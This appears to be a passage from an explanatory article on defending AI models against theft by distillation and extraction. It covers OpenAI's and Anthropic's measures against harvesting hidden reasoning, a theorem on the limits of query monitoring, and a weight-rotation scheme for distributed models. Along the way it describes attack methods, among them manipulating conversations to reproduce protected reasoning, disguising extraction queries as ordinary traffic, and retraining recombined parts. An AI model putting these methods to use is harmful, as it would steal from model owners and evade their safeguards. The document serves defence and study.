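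OpenAI faced a similar problem in the campaign it disclosed in September. It says the operators manipulated interactions with the model to reproduce its protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's classifiers now check the instructions a model sends to outside tools for hidden reasoning. If a user edits an earlier message, the service also discards the reasoning that followed it, so the user can't alter the conversation and then ask the model to explain its earlier thoughts.

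日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that the average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra resists the methods OpenAI tested, but weaker evidence that it will resist future attackers, who will look for other methods.

None of these measures depends on the architecture of the victim or the surrogate, but which ones apply depends on the product. An image classifier, for example, has no written reasoning to hide. Hiding reasoning also hurts honest users. O'Shei argues that they pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, since the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Without it, they may discover the problem only after the model has done damage.

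### Why less harvested data may not mean less copying

Anthropic's figure measures what distillers collected, not what their models learned. The two can differ greatly because models often learn the most from the first examples. In the graph experiments by Xu and colleagues, cutting queries by 90% lowered fidelity by only about ten points. The same could be true of language models, though they may respond differently. Interconnects argues that the benefits of distillation are very uneven, and that a small amount of data from the best model can greatly improve some abilities.

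A large campaign can remain large even after a steep reduction. Cutting MiniMax's 13 million exchanges by 90% would leave 1.3 million, and cutting them by 99% would still leave about 130,000, close to the number Anthropic reported for DeepSeek and called an industrial-scale campaign. Companies also keep the data they have already collected and can use it to train later models.

Distillers can switch to data that is easier to obtain. Anthropic had already caught DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such text may be a good substitute for the model's original reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues report that simple attacks using data readily available from current services, followed by reinforcement learning, improved a student model's reasoning as much as sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces.

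This seems to conflict with OpenAI's experiment, in which students learned more from complete reasoning than from summaries. The results may be compatible, since OpenAI measured cybersecurity skills and used only light reinforcement learning, while Javaheri and colleagues consider attackers who reconstruct the missing steps and can train further. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that earlier studies disagree about how distillation and reinforcement learning compare when used separately, which makes it hard to judge the value of stolen reasoning.

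Anthropic can also count only the harvesting it detects or can estimate. If distillers have become better at imitating ordinary customers, some of the apparent fall could be a fall in detection. Restricting access to reasoning affects undetected accounts too, so worse detection probably doesn't explain the whole fall. A better test would be to train identical student models on data collected before and after the new measures, give them the same reinforcement learning, and compare their abilities.

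### The limits of watching queries

Attackers are easier to detect when they are careless. According to Anthropic, distillers sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, though a single copy of such a prompt can look harmless. Wen and colleagues describe ADAGE, a similar defence for graph networks that monitors how diverse a customer's queries are and blocks suspicious patterns. It can act only after a number of queries, so the attacker gets some answers first.

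An observational defence decides whether to accept a client's queries by examining their statistical pattern, but a careful attacker can choose queries that look ordinary. Such a defence is complete if it lets honest clients use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers from extracting the model. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) proved that for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent, no efficient observational defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound.

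The proof uses covert learning, in which the attacker hides informative questions inside queries that look like they came from an honest client. Only the attacker has the secret needed to turn the answers into a copy of the model. An efficient defence cannot tell these queries from honest ones, so it must accept both or reject both.

This depends on a cryptographic assumption called learning parity with noise. Someone with a secret string of bits repeatedly picks random positions in it and reports whether the number of ones there is odd or even, but sometimes gives the wrong answer. The assumption is that recovering a long secret from such reports is extremely hard, even with a great deal of computing time. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.

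The theorem holds however the owner builds the model, since a transformer or a convolutional network can also compute a small decision tree. But it does not show that every transformer is easy to extract covertly. Most useful networks are not known to have small equivalent trees, and disguising queries as realistic photographs or conversations may be much harder than disguising strings of bits. The number of queries is polynomial in the size of the problem, which could still be more than a real attacker could make.

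The result also covers only defences that examine the queries. Anthropic connected accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and network addresses. A distiller could leave this evidence even if it disguised every prompt perfectly. An owner can also limit the number of queries or change the answers. Identity checks and query limits work for any class of model, but they inconvenience honest customers, and resellers with thousands of accounts can get around them.

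### Keeping the weights incomplete

A company that runs its model on its own servers can protect the weights with ordinary security and the hardware defences described earlier. Protecting them is harder when many strangers train and run a model together on their own computers, each holding some of its layers. Someone who repeatedly leaves and rejoins under new names could eventually collect every layer.

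Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, make parts collected at different times incompatible. Let $V$ be the last weight matrix in one part and $U$ the first in the next. At regular intervals, the system picks a random invertible matrix $T$ and replaces them with

$$V'=VT,\qquad U'=T^{-1}U$$

Since $V'U'=VU$, the model still computes the same function. The same algebra that lets a thief hide a watermark here protects the owner.

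In the simplest case, each matrix is a single number. If the first part multiplies by 2 and the second by 3, together they multiply by 6. With $T=5$, the two numbers become 10 and 0.6, whose product is still 6. But a thief who combines the old 2 with the new 0.6 gets 1.2. The participants discard each $T$ after using it, and newcomers have to wait before joining, so a thief can't easily obtain the matrices needed to align old and new parts.

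Suppose the model has $S$ parts, each with $R$ copies running at once, and an attacker controls a share $p$ of all the computers. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a compatible set within $T_n$ time steps as

$$(T_n-2)(3pR)^S$$

With $p=0.01$, $R=10$, $S=24$ and 10,000 time steps, this is about three in a billion. Without the random matrices, the attacker would almost certainly collect everything. Even with them, the estimate is 66% if the model has only eight parts, so the protection depends on dividing the model into many parts and keeping the number of copies low.

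The method covers fully connected layers, convolution, recurrent networks and attention, as long as each boundary has a weight matrix on at least one side. Residual connections help because they make each part depend on the random matrices at both of its boundaries. Normalisation is difficult because it acts on the transformed vectors before the next weight matrix can undo the change. Long and colleagues solve this for RMSNorm, which many current language models use. Convolutional networks with batch normalisation and vision transformers with ordinary layer normalisation would need a different solution or a design change.

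In tests on language models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on predictions in 32-bit arithmetic. Lower precision needs more care because rounding errors accumulate. Changing the weights every 30 seconds made inference 3% slower and used 10% more GPU memory. This overhead is much smaller than that of the random layer-switching that Kurian and colleagues tested against power measurements.

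An attacker can still join incompatible parts and retrain the result. Long and colleagues found that this took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train the model from scratch. That is a lot of training, but it could still save a well-funded attacker up to 40% of the training data. The protection also doesn't affect functional extraction, because the complete network gives customers the same answers as before, and an attacker can train a surrogate on those answers without collecting any weights.
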